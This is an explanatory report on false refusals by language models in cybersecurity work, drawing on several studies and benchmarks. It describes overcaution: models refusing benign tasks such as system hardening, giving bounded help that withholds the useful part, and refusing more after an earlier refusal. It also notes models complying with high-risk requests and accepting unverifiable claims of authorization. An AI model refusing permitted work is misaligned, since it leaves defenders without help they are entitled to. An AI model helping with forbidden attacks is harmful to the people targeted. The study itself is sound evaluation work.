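| To Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.5% |
| To GPT-4o | 10.2% |
| To Llama 3.3 70B | 6.6% |
| System hardening | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

System hardening means changing a system's settings to make it harder to attack. Models refused hardening tasks most often, which is odd because hardening is among the least dangerous kinds of security work. Anthropic, for example, lists defensive configuration as benign.

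Models refused 30.5% of requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of other requests. But the words alone don't explain the refusals. Campbell and colleagues trained classifiers to predict which requests the models would refuse. A classifier that used only the presence of such words and of authorization claims had an AUC of 0.572, little better than guessing. One that used embeddings, which represent the meaning of a text as a list of numbers, reached 0.827. The researchers concluded that models refuse requests that resemble harmful ones in meaning, whatever the user's purpose.

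The refusal rates are probably too high. The researchers counted an answer as a refusal if it contained any of a set of phrases typical of refusals. These included "potentially malicious" and "could be used for", which a helpful answer about malware might also contain. When three of the researchers labelled 200 answers by hand, they judged 35% to be refusals, while the automatic method flagged 50%. The method flagged a far smaller share of the full dataset, so the sample was evidently not typical and can't be used to correct the 12.2%. The error could be largest for malware analysis, where such phrases are most natural.

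The rates for individual tasks may also be imprecise. The paper doesn't give the number of requests in each category, so 43.8% could mean 7 refusals out of 16 or 70 out of 160.

Since the competition data contains no requests that count as malicious, it can't show whether Llama's low refusal rate reflects good judgement.

### Why stating authorization might backfire

Models refused 21.8% of the requests in which the user signalled authorization, for example by saying they were on the defending team, and 11.6% of the others. Among requests containing a word like "exploit", models refused 50.0% of those with an authorization signal and 28.7% of those without one.

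Campbell and colleagues suggest two explanations. A justification may alert the model that a request is sensitive, or the model may have learned to distrust such claims because attackers often make them. Both are plausible, but students may have mentioned authorization mainly when they wanted something risky. In that case, the models could have been reacting to the task rather than the claim.

To test this, the researchers used a model to rewrite the refused requests without the authorization signals while keeping their technical content. The refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. This is better evidence than the original comparison, but the researchers rewrote only the refused requests. Models don't always give the same answer twice, so some of these requests might have succeeded on a second attempt without any changes. The researchers don't report resending the original requests, which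 would have shown how much of the drop came from chance.

Rewording can change an answer for other reasons too. *When Safety Blocks Sense* (2025) describes models that make contradictory decisions about paraphrases with the same intent. In the example Campbell and colleagues print, the rewrite removed the mention of a competition but also changed how the user described the tool's purpose.

Their definition of authorization is also broad, since it includes phrases like "our network" and "competition", which people can use without claiming permission. The published rates imply that only about 6% of the requests, or roughly 135, contained any such signal. Far fewer can have also contained a word like "exploit", so the 50.0% figure may rest on a handful of requests.

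A stronger experiment would send every request several times with a claim of permission and several times without it. Saebo and colleagues came closer when they added explanations to requests for 50 tasks, and the effect depended on the model. In the example from Irregular, changing the stated purpose led three models to comply. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepts claims of authorization it can't verify somewhat more readily than Opus 5 does. So stating authorization doesn't always raise refusals. A firm should measure how such claims affect both false refusals and false compliance in its own model, because a claim that gets an honest tester more help may also work for someone who is lying.

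### Partial answers and earlier conversation

Counting refusals misses answers that are polite but useless. In their benchmark, called 3R-Bench, Yang and colleagues recorded four outcomes:

- **Refusal:** the model gives no meaningful help.
- **Bounded help:** the model gives some useful information but withholds the operational part.
- **Compliance:** the model provides what the user asked for.
- **Provider block:** the company's system stops the request and the model returns no answer.

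Experts classed 50 of the 150 forum questions as benign, 50 as ambiguous and 50 as high-risk. When the researchers sent the ambiguous requests directly to eight models, the models refused only 9 of 400 times. But they gave bounded help 76 times, and providers blocked another 14 requests, so 99 requests received less than full help. GPT-5.6 Terra would look ideal for a penetration tester if false refusals were measured by counting apologies, because it never refused, but it fully helped with only half of the ambiguous requests.

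3R-Bench tests how models respond to a request on its own (refusal), to the same request after earlier answers (repetition), and to a user who works through a task and then asks for another version (revision). For the repetition test, the researchers invented a history in which the model had already refused or accepted the request. Compliance with ambiguous requests was 75.3% without any history, 57.8% after the invented refusals and 81.0% after the invented acceptances. In a smaller experiment with several attempts per request, compliance again fell after refusals but did not rise after acceptances.

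One mistaken refusal might make the model less helpful to an honest tester for the rest of the conversation. The effect varies with the type of work, though, as models still fully answered 397 of 400 benign requests after an invented refusal.

The revision test used half of the requests, and overall compliance fell after the staged conversations. The results by category show how false refusals and false compliance each changed.

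| Requests | Full help when asked directly | Full help after a staged conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | 99.5% | 90.0% |
| Ambiguous | 72.0% | 49.5% |
| High-risk | 51.0% | 32.0% |

The models became safer with high-risk requests but less useful with benign ones. If we count anything short of full help as a refusal, Youden's J for the benign and high-risk requests rises from 0.49 to 0.58, which is an improvement by that measure even though one in ten benign requests no longer got a full answer.

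More than half of the answers that changed from compliance to refusal mentioned the earlier conversation, compared with 5% of those that stayed compliant. Yang and colleagues suggest that the conversation may help some models infer the user's goal, though the drop in compliance with benign requests is also consistent with general caution.

Calling the 51.0% a false compliance rate would also assume that the experts were right about which requests a model should refuse. One high-risk request came from someone who wanted to know whether their own website could withstand login attempts from many addresses. Yang and colleagues note that this user was asking for a way around a limit on login attempts, and their experts decided that a model should refuse. A firm with a contract to test that site would want an answer, and if it used these labels unchanged, it would count some of its model's most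 useful answers as failures.

GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the test, also labelled the answers, including its own. Human experts reviewed 200 answers from the direct and repetition tests and confirmed all the labels after discussion, so using a tested model as the labeller probably did not distort the main results much. The labels don't show whether any code in the answers worked.

### What a report on a security model should contain

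Neither *Defensive Refusal Bias* nor 3R-Bench tested a model fine-tuned for security, and neither checked whether models refused harmful requests unrelated to security. For specialized models, Cisco's reports lack a false refusal rate, and OpenAI published a completion rate for GPT-5.6-Cyber but no false compliance rate.

To judge such a model, a reader would need at least three separate results.

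| Result | Example requests | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted cyber work | An exploit for an agreed target, analysis of a malware sample | Refusals, partial answers, blocks and whether the finished work is correct |
| Forbidden cyber work | Ransomware, an attack on a system outside the scope | How often the model helps, including partial help |
| Unrelated harms | Bomb recipes, encouragement of self-harm, fraud | How often the model helps, for each subject separately |

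The firm has to write the first two lists from its own policy, because a borrowed benchmark may put exploit development on the wrong list. It should also run all three tests on the original model, so readers can see what the fine-tuning changed.

A model that does well on tests of forbidden cyber work still needs to be tested for unrelated harms. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 refused malicious coding requests about as often as Mythos 5. But in Anthropic's general safety tests, which cover subjects such as self-harm and elections, it gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models did.

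The number of prompts also matters, particularly when failures are rare. If a model refuses all *n* forbidden prompts in a test, the tester can be 95% confident only that its failure rate on similar prompts is below about 3/*n*. A perfect score on 61 prompts is therefore consistent with a failure rate of almost 5%, and a firm would need about 300 prompts, all refused, to show a rate below 1%. Running the same 61 prompts ten times would not lower this limit, because repeated runs measure how consistent the model is on those prompts, not how it handles new ones.
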